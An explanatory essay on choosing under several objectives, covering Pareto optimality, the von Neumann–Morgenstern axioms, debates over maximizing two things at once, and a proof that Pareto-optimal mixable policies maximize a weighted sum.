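# Maximizing several values at once: trade-offs, Pareto choice and the division of one utility function by domain and time

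## Options, objectives, utility and the Pareto frontier

Most important choices affect several things people value. A better-paid job may leave less free time, and a medical treatment may lengthen a life while making it less comfortable. Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, an organization or a machine that makes choices) should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard theory, a rational agent maximizes one quantity, its expected utility. An agent with several values seems not to fit this theory, because it wants more of several quantities and often cannot maximize them all at once. Whether it does fit depends on what "utility" means and how the several values enter into it.

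### Four jobs

Suppose that someone has four job offers and cares about two things, pay and free time, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

An *objective* is one thing the agent cares about, measured by a function that gives each option a number. Here the objectives are pay and free time, and a job's list of scores, such as (9, 2) for job A, is its *objective vector*. Real vectors are longer, and *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon, 1968), a survey for the RAND Corporation, describes jobs by prestige, location, salary and advancement opportunities.

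Job B offers more pay and more free time than job D, so anyone who wants more of both has no reason to choose D over B. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates D. An option is *Pareto-optimal*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no available option dominates it. Jobs A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of objective vectors of all Pareto-optimal options, here (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9). Because the frontier contains vectors rather than jobs, a fifth offer that also scored (6, 6) would add a Pareto-optimal job but no new point on the frontier. Engineers use separate names for the two. *Multiswarm comprehensive learning particle swarm optimization for solving multiobjective optimization problems*, for example, calls the Pareto-optimal options the Pareto set and their vectors the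 Pareto front.

Dominance is attractive because it needs no common unit. We can see that B beats D without deciding what an hour is worth in money, and *Multi-objective resistance-capacitance optimization algorithm*, another engineering paper, gives this as the reason for using dominance where objectives differ in scale and unit. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Job A is 3 points better than B on pay and 4 points worse on free time, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of B and C, and of A and C, so dominance eliminates only D and leaves the other three offers unranked.

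Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, treat this as the usual situation. Nobody can share out a pie by giving the maximum amount to each child, they point out, and nobody can maximize benefits while minimizing costs. (Sometimes a single option does come first on every objective, but none of the four jobs does.)

B is the only offer that dominates D, so if the employer withdrew B, D would become Pareto-optimal. Ruling out D also assumes that the agent cares only about pay and free time. If D's office is a short walk from home and B's is an hour away, the commute is a third objective, and B may no longer dominate D when it is included. The result also depends on how finely the agent divides its objectives. B has more free time than D in total, but D might have more at weekends, in which case B would no longer dominate D if the agent treated weekday and weekend free time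 as separate objectives.

To choose among A, B and C, the agent needs an *exchange rate*, which is how much of one objective it would give up for one more unit of another. Moving from B to A gains 3 points of pay and loses 4 of free time, so it suits only an agent that would give up at least 4/3 of a point of free time for a point of pay. Moving from B to C gains 3 points of free time and loses 4 of pay, so it suits only an agent that would give up at most 3/4 of a point of free time for a point of pay. An agent whose rate lies between 3/4 and 4/3 does best with B. The rate need not stay constant, and most people would give up free time less readily when they have little left.

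### Preferences and ordinal utility

Exchange rates describe how an agent compares options, and decision theorists usually start from the comparisons themselves. A *preference relation* records, for each pair of options, whether the agent finds the first at least as good as the second. The agent strictly prefers B to A if it finds B at least as good as A but not the reverse, and it is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, calls two options incomparable if the agent finds neither at least as good as the other. Most philosophers use "preference" to mean a judgment about which option is more desirable, which explains a choice but is distinct from it.

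Now suppose that the agent can compare every pair of options and that its comparisons contain no cycles. If there are finitely many options, it can rank them all, with ties allowed, and give each one a number that reflects its rank. An *ordinal utility function* u assigns numbers so that u(X) is at least u(Y) exactly when the agent finds X at least as good as Y. If an agent ranks the jobs B, A, C, D from best to worst, their utilities could be 4, 3, 2, 1 or 100, 7, 6, 0, because only the order of the numbers matters.

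This makes ordinal utilities useless for averaging, as Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson show with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. One pair of prizes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, with each prize in a pair equally likely. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four prizes but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now looks better. An agent that has to act under risk therefore needs utilities whose differences are meaningful.

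### Lotteries and the VNM axioms

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, obtained such numbers from preferences between lotteries, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926. A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, for instance job B with probability 3/4 and job D with probability 1/4. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. Its *expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

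EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The four conditions on preferences between lotteries, the *VNM axioms*, are these.

1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. Offered A and C, it prefers A, prefers C or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An agent that prefers B to A and A to C also prefers B to C.
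3. *Continuity*: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. For an agent that ranks A between B and D, some chance of B, with D otherwise, matches A for certain.
4. *Independence*: X is at least as good as Y exactly when a lottery that yields X with some probability p above zero, and Z otherwise, is at least as good as the lottery with Y in place of X. An agent that prefers B to A also prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C.

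The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes, as long as the agent has preferences over all lotteries on those outcomes. Its preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b with a > 0, as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius.

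Consider an agent that maximizes expected utility and ranks four jobs, from best to worst, as B, A, C, D. Let u(B) = 1 and u(D) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a 75% chance of B (with D otherwise), then u(A) = 0.75. If it is indifferent between C for certain and a 40% chance of B (with D otherwise), then u(C) = 0.4. These two indifferences determine its preferences between all other lotteries over the four jobs. For example, a coin toss between A and C has expected utility 0.575, while a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D has expected utility 0.6, so the agent must prefer the second lottery. If the scale instead runs from 1 for D to 5 for B, the expected utilities become 3.3 and 3.4, and the agent still prefers the second lottery.

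All four axioms have critics. Doubts about completeness are directly relevant to agents with several values, because such agents may be unable to rank some options. The usual defence of transitivity is that intransitive preferences can lead to sure losses. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, and ends with the original slice and a penny less. Judged by the diner's own preferences, doing nothing dominates this result.

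Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries some chance of death.

The hardest case for independence is one the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Steele and Stefánsson present a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, while the risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option that can pay $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. With u($0) = 0, the first requires that 0.34·u($2,400) exceed 0.33·u($2,500),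 and the second requires the opposite.

One reply is that the outcomes are badly described. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 includes regret, so it is worse than merely winning nothing. In effect, the agent has an objective that the table of prizes left out. This reply works, but a sufficiently inventive description could excuse any violation in the same way. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2013) keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the theory, so that what an outcome contributes to an option may depend on what else could have happened.

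The theorem takes probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage (1954) derived them, along with utilities, from an agent's preferences between acts with uncertain results. An agent can also make a series of choices over time. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations, such as "take job B, and move to job A if no promotion has come within two years". Given the chances of promotion, each policy amounts to a lottery over whole careers, and an agent can rank policies by expected utility as it ranks single acts.

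### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can satisfy the axioms without ever calculating a utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, and no single purchase is large relative to his budget, his decisions will look as though he put a constant price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between. A price of $510,000 then describes his decisions as well as $590,000 does. He may have no figure in mind, and may even find the idea of such a price repugnant.

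In the VNM sense, a *utility function* ranks options as the agent's preferences do, whatever those preferences are about. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent seeks pleasure. Readers may think it does because Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians after him used "utility" for something close to happiness. Someone may take job C to nurse a sick father, knowing that she would be happier in job B. Her utility function ranks C above B, but her welfare, meaning how well her own life goes for her, may be higher in B. Her preferences may also rest on moral considerations, and a description of an outcome can include that she had to lie to bring it about.

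The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility a person has had over a lifetime, or whether one person's utility exceeds another's. For example, two people can rank all lotteries over three holidays in the same order, even if one would love the top-ranked holiday and the other only dislikes it less than the rest.

An agent with a single utility scale can still care about different kinds of things. The number attached to job A summarizes comparisons that the agent has made or would make. It is not an ingredient that pay and free time share, and the agent has no reason to pursue it *instead of* them. The essay suggests that one could equally well express every value in units of a particular pleasure, such as watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds.

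Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) think the theorem establishes even less. They argue that theorems of this type can neither explain what utilities are nor justify the rule that one should maximize their expectation. The objection has some force, because a person can have consistent preferences that don't serve their real ends, as when someone consistently pursues the wrong job. An agent with several values can use the theorem to test whether its preferences are consistent, but not to decide what to prefer.

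### From objectives to utility

The objectives and the utility function do different work. Each objective scores the options in one respect. The utility function takes the whole objective vector and returns one number, and it is there that the agent's exchange rates enter. Three agents can accept the same scores for the four jobs and still choose differently:

| Job | 2 × pay + free time | pay + 2 × free time | pay × free time |
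|---|---|---|---|
| A | **20** | 13 | 18 |
| B | 18 | 18 | **36** |
| C | 13 | **20** | 18 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 25 |

D cannot come first under any utility function that rises with each objective, because B will always score higher. Yet the agent in the last column, who cares about balance, ranks the dominated job D above both A and C. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option is better in every respect, so an agent can still prefer a dominated option to it.

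The difference between scores and utilities is clearest when there is risk. Suppose the products in the last column are that agent's VNM utilities, and it can choose between D and a coin toss between A and C. The toss has average scores of 5.5 for pay and 5.5 for free time, both higher than D's. But the agent prefers D, because D has a utility of 25 and the toss has an expected utility of 18. The toss would give it one lopsided job or the other, never a job that scores 5.5 on both. An agent whose utility was pay plus free time would take the toss, which would have an expected utility of 11, compared with 10 for D.

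## Whether two things can be maximized at once

None of the four jobs has both the highest pay and the most free time. Several well-known writers have made the much stronger claim that nobody can maximize two things at once, whatever the options are.

### The impossibility claim

Early in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that two functions cannot in general be maximized at once, because one has no maximum where the other has one. They thought the slogan "greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" contradicts itself if taken literally, since it asks for two maxima together. They compared it to telling a firm to get the highest prices and the highest turnover. In their view, anyone who means that one aim comes before the other, or that some weighted average should be as high as possible, ought to say so.

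Two things cannot in general be maximized at once, though there are exceptions. The ecologist Garrett Hardin allowed none in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), his essay on population growth. He wrote that maximizing two variables at the same time is mathematically impossible, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern and tracing the principle back to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert. He concluded that no finite world could achieve the utilitarian goal of the greatest good for the greatest number.

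Hardin also gave a biological reason, which he thought sufficient by itself. A human body needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day just to stay alive, and work and recreation need more. If the energy supply is fixed, the largest possible population would use all of it to stay alive. This is the better of his two arguments, because it identifies the resource that must be divided between supporting more people and giving each of them a better life. It also shows that the conflict depends on facts about food and bodies, not on mathematics alone.

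### Jensen's argument about firms

The best-known modern version comes from a dispute over whether managers should serve the shareholders or all the firm's "stakeholders", including employees, customers and local communities. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that stakeholder theory gives managers no usable goal. His argument has five steps.

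1. To act purposefully, managers must be able to tell whether a decision makes things better or worse.
2. A list of objectives does not settle this when a decision improves one and harms another. A price cut, for example, may raise market share and lower this year's profit.
3. Managers therefore need a rule for such trade-offs, and a complete rule amounts to a single-valued objective, a function that gives each decision one score.
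4. In the absence of monopoly and of externalities (effects on outsiders, such as pollution), social welfare is highest when each firm maximizes its total market value.
5. The score should therefore be the firm's long-run market value.

Jensen thought that nobody can hold managers to account without such a score, and he suspected that this helps explain why so many of them like stakeholder theory. Under what he called "enlightened value maximization", managers still consider every stakeholder, including employees and customers, but settle the trade-offs by long-run market value.

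He also conceded that managers need not find the actual maximum, as long as they can tell when they are doing better. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether managers can compare any two decisions, and much less on the impossibility of two maxima. If they can, and their comparisons contain no cycles, then a single function represents their ranking, at least for finitely many decisions. But purposeful action may need less than a complete ranking. Someone who swaps job D for job B does better on both objectives, and can know this without deciding how much of one objective is worth giving up for the other.

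Steps 4 and 5 need a separate defence. A stakeholder theorist could accept the first three steps and write down a function that counts wages and clean air alongside profit, since that function also gives a single number, as market value does. The case for market value depends on step 4, which does not cover a firm that pollutes a river.

Malcolm Rogge took the stakeholder side in *Bringing Corporate Governance Down to Earth* (2020), written after 181 chief executives of large American companies pledged to deliver value to all stakeholders. He rejects Jensen's conditions for purposeful choice. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "culmination outcomes", which are end results alone, and "comprehensive outcomes", which include how those results came about. Managers, he argues, almost never face a purely technical choice, free of ethics and politics, in which they could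 maximize a single score. Since nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, maximization can't be their general rule. It might apply when a board is selling the company, because a Delaware court held in the 1986 *Revlon* case that the board's duty was then to get the most value for the shareholders. Otherwise, Rogge would have managers consult a "dashboard of indicators" rather than a speedometer.

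The dashboard does not answer step 2, because a manager whose decision would raise both wages and emissions still has to judge whether the change is worth making. Sen's distinction doesn't rule out a single function either, because a description of an outcome can include the process that led to it. Rogge raises a more serious challenge by questioning whether managers have a ranking before they deliberate about a particular case. Jensen answers that outsiders cannot check such judgments, which is a reason to want a ranking but doesn't show that managers have one.

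### When the maxima coincide

If there are finitely many options and two objectives, some option is best on both exactly when the Pareto frontier is a single vector.

1. If option X is best on both, then any option with a different vector does no better than X on either objective and worse on at least one, so X dominates it, and X's vector is the whole frontier.
2. Conversely, if the frontier is a single vector v, take the options with the highest score on objective 1 and, among them, one with the highest score on objective 2. No option dominates it, so its vector is v, and v contains the highest score on objective 1.
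3. Swapping the objectives shows that v also contains the highest score on objective 2, so any option with vector v is best on both.

The frontier of the four jobs contains three vectors, so no job maximizes both pay and free time. If a fifth job scored (9, 9), it would dominate the other four and maximize both. Whether two things can be maximized at once therefore depends on the options, so Hardin's version is false as a statement of logic.

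The proof requires finitely many options, because an infinite set may contain no highest score. Suppose one job scores (9, 2) and the rest all score 1 for pay, with free time of 3, 4, 5 and so on forever. Each of these other jobs is dominated by the next, so the frontier contains only (9, 2), even though no job offers the most free time.

If two objectives always rise together, any option that maximizes one also maximizes the other. A baker who charges a fixed price maximizes revenue by selling as many loaves as possible. Jensen exempted objectives that are monotonic transformations of each other, so that all options rank in the same order on both. His exemption is narrower than it needs to be, because two objectives can be maximized at once if the same option is best on both. With the (9, 9) job on offer, A and C still rank in opposite orders on pay and free time, but the (9, 9) job is best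 on both. Adding options can remove a shared maximum. If the baker also sets the price, selling the last few loaves may require a discount that lowers revenue.

Objectives can also have a common maximum because they depend on separate choices. Suppose one objective depends only on x, the other only on y, and the agent can combine any x with any y. The agent can then choose the best x and the best y. For example, someone can pick both the most scenic walk to work and the most interesting book for the evening. This stops working if both choices draw on the same limited budget, because spending more on x leaves less for y.

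Jan Tinbergen set out a related principle, known to economists as Tinbergen's rule, in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). A government that wants to reach several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. A shower works the same way. Suppose the hot tap supplies water at 60°C and the cold tap at 10°C, and someone wants 10 litres a minute at 40°C. Six litres of hot and four of cold give exactly that. With only one tap, they could set the flow but not the temperature. A second hot tap wouldn't help, because it would have the same effects as the first and so wouldn't be an independent instrument.

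Tinbergen's rule concerns hitting targets, but maximizing is harder. The same two taps cannot give the strongest flow and the hottest water at once, because the cold tap must be fully open for the strongest flow and shut for the hottest water. To guarantee two maxima, an agent needs a way to improve each objective without harming the other.

### How often they coincide

Suppose two objectives rank N options independently and without ties. The option that comes first on one objective is equally likely to hold any position on the other, so it comes first on both with probability 1/N. That is a 25% chance with four options and 1% with a hundred.

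The number of undominated options is also easy to work out. List the options from best to worst on objective 1. The option in position k escapes dominance only if it beats all k − 1 options above it on objective 2. Since any of these k options is equally likely to be the best of them on objective 2, the probability is 1/k. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

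When two objectives are independent, the expected number of options that no other option beats on both is about 2.1 out of four, 5.2 out of a hundred and 14.4 out of a million. So when there are many options, dominance eliminates nearly all of them but rarely leaves only one.

More objectives make dominance much weaker. With three, the option in position k must escape dominance on the other two objectives by every option above it. Among k options, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k are undominated on two objectives, so its chance is that sum divided by k. Repeating the step gives the figures for four. For 100 options and independent rankings, the results are:

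| Objectives | Chance that one option is best on all | Expected undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27.9 |

Mathematicians have studied these averages for decades. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) cites a 1978 paper on them by Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson. Experiments on artificial problems show the same growth. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) used problems in which an option is a string of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto-optimal. The share rose to about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty, so dominance ruled out almost no options.

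Objectives in real problems are seldom independent. A fast train connection, for example, often has few changes. Müller-Hannemann and Weihe (2006) searched the German railway timetable for connections that were undominated on travel time, fare and number of changes, and never found more than eight between any two stations. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) suggests correlation between the objectives as one possible explanation for the small number.

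Artificial problems allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can set the correlation between objectives, from −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, to 1, where they rise in exact proportion. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counted local optima, which are options that no slightly altered version dominates. In one class of problems with two objectives, the average count fell from 82,093 at a correlation of −0.9 to 672 at 0.9. Many local optima are not Pareto-optimal, because an option that differs in several choices may dominate them. But *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found that the number of Pareto-optimal options also falls as correlation rises.

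Even so, a short frontier usually contains more than one vector. If scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.5, the better of two options on one objective is also better on the other with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the scores are independent. But for any correlation below 1, the chance that the same option is best on both objectives falls towards zero as options are added. A reader of *Why the tails come apart*, a blog post by the physician Gregory Lewis, simulated how high the correlation must be for the same item to come first on both measures more than half the time, and found that it must be above roughly 0.95, or somewhat lower for samples of a hundred or fewer. The result is informal, and the reader was not certain the simulation was correct, but it gives a rough idea of how closely two objectives must agree before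 one should expect a common maximum.

### Suspicious convergence

In a later essay, *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis gives the example of Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Lewis thinks Eleanor should suspect that Oliver's enthusiasm for opera has shaped his view about welfare, because what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another.

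He gives two reasons why the best option for one objective differs from the best for another, even when the objectives are correlated. The first is chance, because many options are nearly as good as the best for the arts, and one of them will probably do better on the other things that affect welfare. The second is specialization. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite runners train for running at the expense of throwing.

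A calculation shows how strong the suspicion should be. Suppose Eleanor starts with a 5% credence that the opera is best for both purposes. Oliver would certainly say so if it were true, and his attachment to opera gives him a 30% chance of saying so if it were false. After hearing him, she should raise her credence only to about 15%. If an impartial expert with a 1% chance of making the same mistake told her instead, she should raise her credence to about 84%.

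Lewis acknowledges that Oliver may be biased and still be right. Convergence is also less surprising when there are few options, when the correlation is very high, or when someone can point to a mechanism. For example, if a vaccine keeps children in school by keeping them healthy, the programme that does most for health could easily do most for attendance too. Lewis does not object to weaker claims. It would be odd if a vegan diet were the best possible diet for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but someone can reasonably believe that it is best for animals and good for the environment and health.

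### What "maximizing both" can mean

The phrase "maximizing two things" has at least five meanings, and which of the original four jobs a person should choose depends on the meaning. People who use the phrase often don't mean that a single option is highest on both.

| Meaning | Selected job |
|---|---|
| A common maximum: best on both objectives | none |
| An undominated choice | A, B or C |
| The maximum of an aggregate, such as pay × free time | B |
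| A priority rule: highest pay, with free time only to break ties | A |
| A maximum subject to a minimum level: highest pay with free time of at least 5 | B |

The impossibility claim applies only to common maxima. An agent can always choose an undominated option from a finite set, but here three jobs are undominated. Aggregates, priority rules and minimum levels narrow the choice further by settling how much one objective counts when it conflicts with the other. The aggregate and the minimum level both select B from this list, but they can select different jobs from another list. If a job that scored (7, 5) became available, the agent with the minimum level would take it for the extra pay, while the agent that maximizes the product would stay with B, because B's product is 36 and the new job's is 35.

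When a company says it maximizes both profit and customer satisfaction, one can therefore ask what it does when the two conflict. Jensen's complaint applies if the company has no answer, but if it has one, it is probably following one of these rules and can meet his demand by stating which.

### Whether everyone maximizes something

One objection to allowing so many meanings is that the claim that a person maximizes something becomes empty. Whatever a person does, we can write down a function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to every alternative, and say that the person maximized it.

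For a single choice the objection is correct. Hannu Nurmi, a political scientist at the University of Turku, notes that when someone chooses the preferred one of two options, they maximize utility by definition. With three or more options, he adds, preferences must meet further conditions. The diner with circular pizza preferences shows why. A utility function for them would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, and no three numbers can do that. (The preferences must be strict. A function that gives every pizza the same number makes any choice a best one, but it doesn't explain why the diner would pay to swap.)

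As with Allais's choices, a finer description of the outcomes can remove the inconsistency, for instance by treating onion pizza chosen over pineapple as different from onion pizza refused in favour of mushroom. But a function built to fit the diner's choices in this way can't predict the next one. Saying that an agent maximizes a function is informative only if we settle in advance what the outcomes are and keep the same function from one choice to the next. The same condition applies to Jensen's demand, since shareholders can't judge a manager by a function that an analyst fits to the manager's decisions afterwards.

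Under that condition, a claim to maximize several objectives has testable consequences. Suppose an agent is said to maximize a fixed function of pay and free time with a constant exchange rate. If it chooses B over A, it values a point of pay at no more than 4/3 of a point of free time. Moving from B to a new job that scored (8, 3) would mean giving up 3 points of free time for 2 points of pay, or 3/2 of a point of free time per point of pay, so the agent must turn the job down. If it accepts, either its exchange rate was not constant or it was not maximizing a fixed function of pay and free time.

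## From efficient choice to a weighted sum

A constant exchange rate is a strong requirement, and so far we have seen no reason to think that a sensible agent must have one. The usual argument is that without one an agent wastes opportunities. If its exchange rate varies from one choice to the next, it can often rearrange its choices to get more of something it wants and no less of anything else.

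### A price for a life

Robert, the hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible, comes from a "taboo trade-offs" experiment from 2000 that Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The experimenters told subjects that Robert could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, for $1,000,000. The hospital could instead spend the money on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. According to Yudkowsky, the main finding was that most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

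The anger makes sense if Robert is weighing a child against money. But equipment and doctors save lives too, so he is really weighing Johnny against other patients. Yudkowsky gives him a list of options that includes these three:

| Purchase | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
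| Liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert buys the liver and turns down dialysis machines, he pays $1,000,000 for one life while refusing to pay about $33,000 for another. For the price of the liver, he could buy ten machines, which would save 30 lives if each machine did as much good as the first.

The same is true of any two programmes that the hospital can expand or shrink a little. Suppose it funds one programme at *a* dollars per life saved and refuses to spend more on another that would save lives for less, at *b* dollars each. Moving M dollars from the first to the second loses M/a lives and gains M/b, which is more. So if no rearrangement would save more lives for the same money, there must be a cut-off price per life, with the hospital funding whatever costs less and refusing whatever costs more.

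Robert may not count all lives equally. If he would let several old people die to save one child, he no longer has the single objective of saving the most lives, but two objectives, saving children and saving old people. Yudkowsky explains this case with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded oranges away for only 2 or 3. Robert can make the same mistake if he trades old people's lives for children's at different rates in different wards, and patients he could have saved will die.

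### Where a single price fails

This argument assumes that the hospital can move money in small amounts. Yudkowsky mentions an option that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million. At $2,000 per life it is a bargain, but Robert has only $100 million. Large projects can also cause trouble when each of them is affordable. Suppose a hospital with a budget of $100 million can choose among three:

| Project | Cost ($ million) | Lives saved |
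|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 66 |
| Q | 50 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 50 |

Q and R together use up the budget and save 100 lives. P with either of the others would cost $110 million, which is over budget, and P alone saves only 66 lives. No other selection saves as many lives as Q and R for the same money or less, so this choice is undominated. But P saves 1.1 lives per million dollars while Q and R save only 1, so a cut-off price high enough to fund Q and R would fund P as well. No single cut-off price would therefore lead to the hospital's choice, even though that choice wastes no money.

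The hospital can save more lives on average if it can choose by lottery. Suppose it funds P alone with probability 20%, and P and Q together with probability 80%. The average cost is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 110 = 100, and the average number of lives saved is 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 116 = 106. That is six more than Q and R save for the same money. A price of $1 million per life also explains the choice of this lottery, because at that price P is well worth funding and Q is exactly on the borderline. But the hospital keeps to its budget only on average, and will overspend by $10 million four times out of five.

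The problem is much smaller when each project is small relative to the budget. Suppose no project costs more than $1 million, and the hospital funds projects starting with the lowest cost per life saved, stopping when the next one doesn't fit. It has less than $1 million left over, and it saves at least 99% of the lives that the best selection within the budget would save.

### The theorem

Lotteries help in the same way with any finite list of objectives. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posted the general theorem on the forum LessWrong, and a contributor called Nisan restated it there in *A fungibility theorem* (2013). Nisan imagines someone with several values, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of human civilization. She can put a number on each but has no rule for trading one off against another.

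Let v₁(p), …, vₙ(p) be the expected values of her n objectives if she follows policy p. The theorem assumes that she can mix policies: for any policies p and q and any probability t, there is a policy r with

vᵢ(r) = t·vᵢ(p) + (1 − t)·vᵢ(q) for every objective i.

She can obtain r by choosing at random today, following p for the rest of her life with probability t and q otherwise.

**Theorem.** If policies can be mixed and p\* is Pareto-optimal, then p\* maximizes c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some nonnegative weights c₁, …, cₙ that are not all zero.

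The theorem needs the condition "not all zero" because every policy maximizes a sum whose weights are all zero. Nisan's statement of the theorem omits this condition, though the proof supplies it.

Mixing fails if the agent dislikes leaving things to chance. Someone who hates choosing her career by coin toss may get less peace of mind from the mixture than from either career. Nisan rules this out by assuming that the coin is not part of the world the agent's values are about.

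Mixing doesn't have to involve chance, however. The theorem still holds if r does at least as well as the average on every objective. An agent can often achieve this by dividing its time or money, as long as each extra hour or dollar brings no more than the one before. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) study the same mathematics in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, with people's utilities in place of objectives, and consider this type of condition mild.

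### Why the weights exist

With two objectives, the proof is easy to picture on a graph. Pay is on the horizontal axis, free time is on the vertical axis, and each policy is a point. Because the agent can mix policies, every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable, so the achievable points fill a region without dents or holes.

Suppose v\* is the point for an undominated policy. The points that are better on both objectives form the quadrant above and to the right of v\*. The region can't overlap this quadrant, because any policy there would dominate the one at v\*. Since neither the region nor the quadrant has a dent, a straight line through v\* can separate them. The line may be level, vertical or sloping down to the right, but it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant.

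The direction perpendicular to this line gives the weights. All points on the line have the same weighted sum, and moving the line towards the quadrant raises that sum. No policy lies beyond the line, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than the one at v\*.

With n objectives, the line becomes a *hyperplane*, the set of all vectors y whose weighted sum c·y equals some fixed number, where c·y stands for c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ. The proof has five steps.

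1. Let V be the set of objective vectors of all policies. It is convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its members, because policies can be mixed. Let Q be the set of vectors that exceed v\* on every objective, which is also convex.
2. V and Q have no member in common, because a policy with a vector in Q would dominate p\*.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, which covers any two non-empty convex sets without a common member, there are numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, such that c·y ≤ c·z for every y in V and every z in Q.
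4. None of these numbers is negative. If cᵢ were negative, we could raise the i-th entry of z as far as we liked. The vector z would stay in Q while c·z fell below c·y, which contradicts step 3.
5. Adding a small number ε to every entry of v\* gives a member of Q. By step 3, c·y ≤ c·v\* + ε(c₁ + … + cₙ) for every y in V. This holds however small ε is, so c·y ≤ c·v\*, and p\* maximizes the weighted sum.

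Step 4 follows an argument in Border's *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (2016). Nisan's proof, in the appendix *Proof of fungibility theorem*, is longer because it uses a region that includes v\* and so touches V. The appendix also mentions that the theorem requires a finite list of objectives and that a Pareto-optimal policy may not exist. At least one exists if V is closed (it includes its boundary) and bounded.

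Among the four job offers, Job B is at a corner of the region, so the separating line there can have a range of slopes. B maximizes the weighted sum for any weight on pay between 3/4 and 4/3 of the weight on free time, the same range of exchange rates that favoured B before. A lottery between A and B lies on the straight edge between them, so it maximizes the sum only when the weight on pay is exactly 4/3 of the weight on free time.

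### Positive weights and zero weights

Conversely, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is always Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy would have a higher weighted sum. This argument doesn't depend on mixing, so it also covers someone choosing once from a short list.

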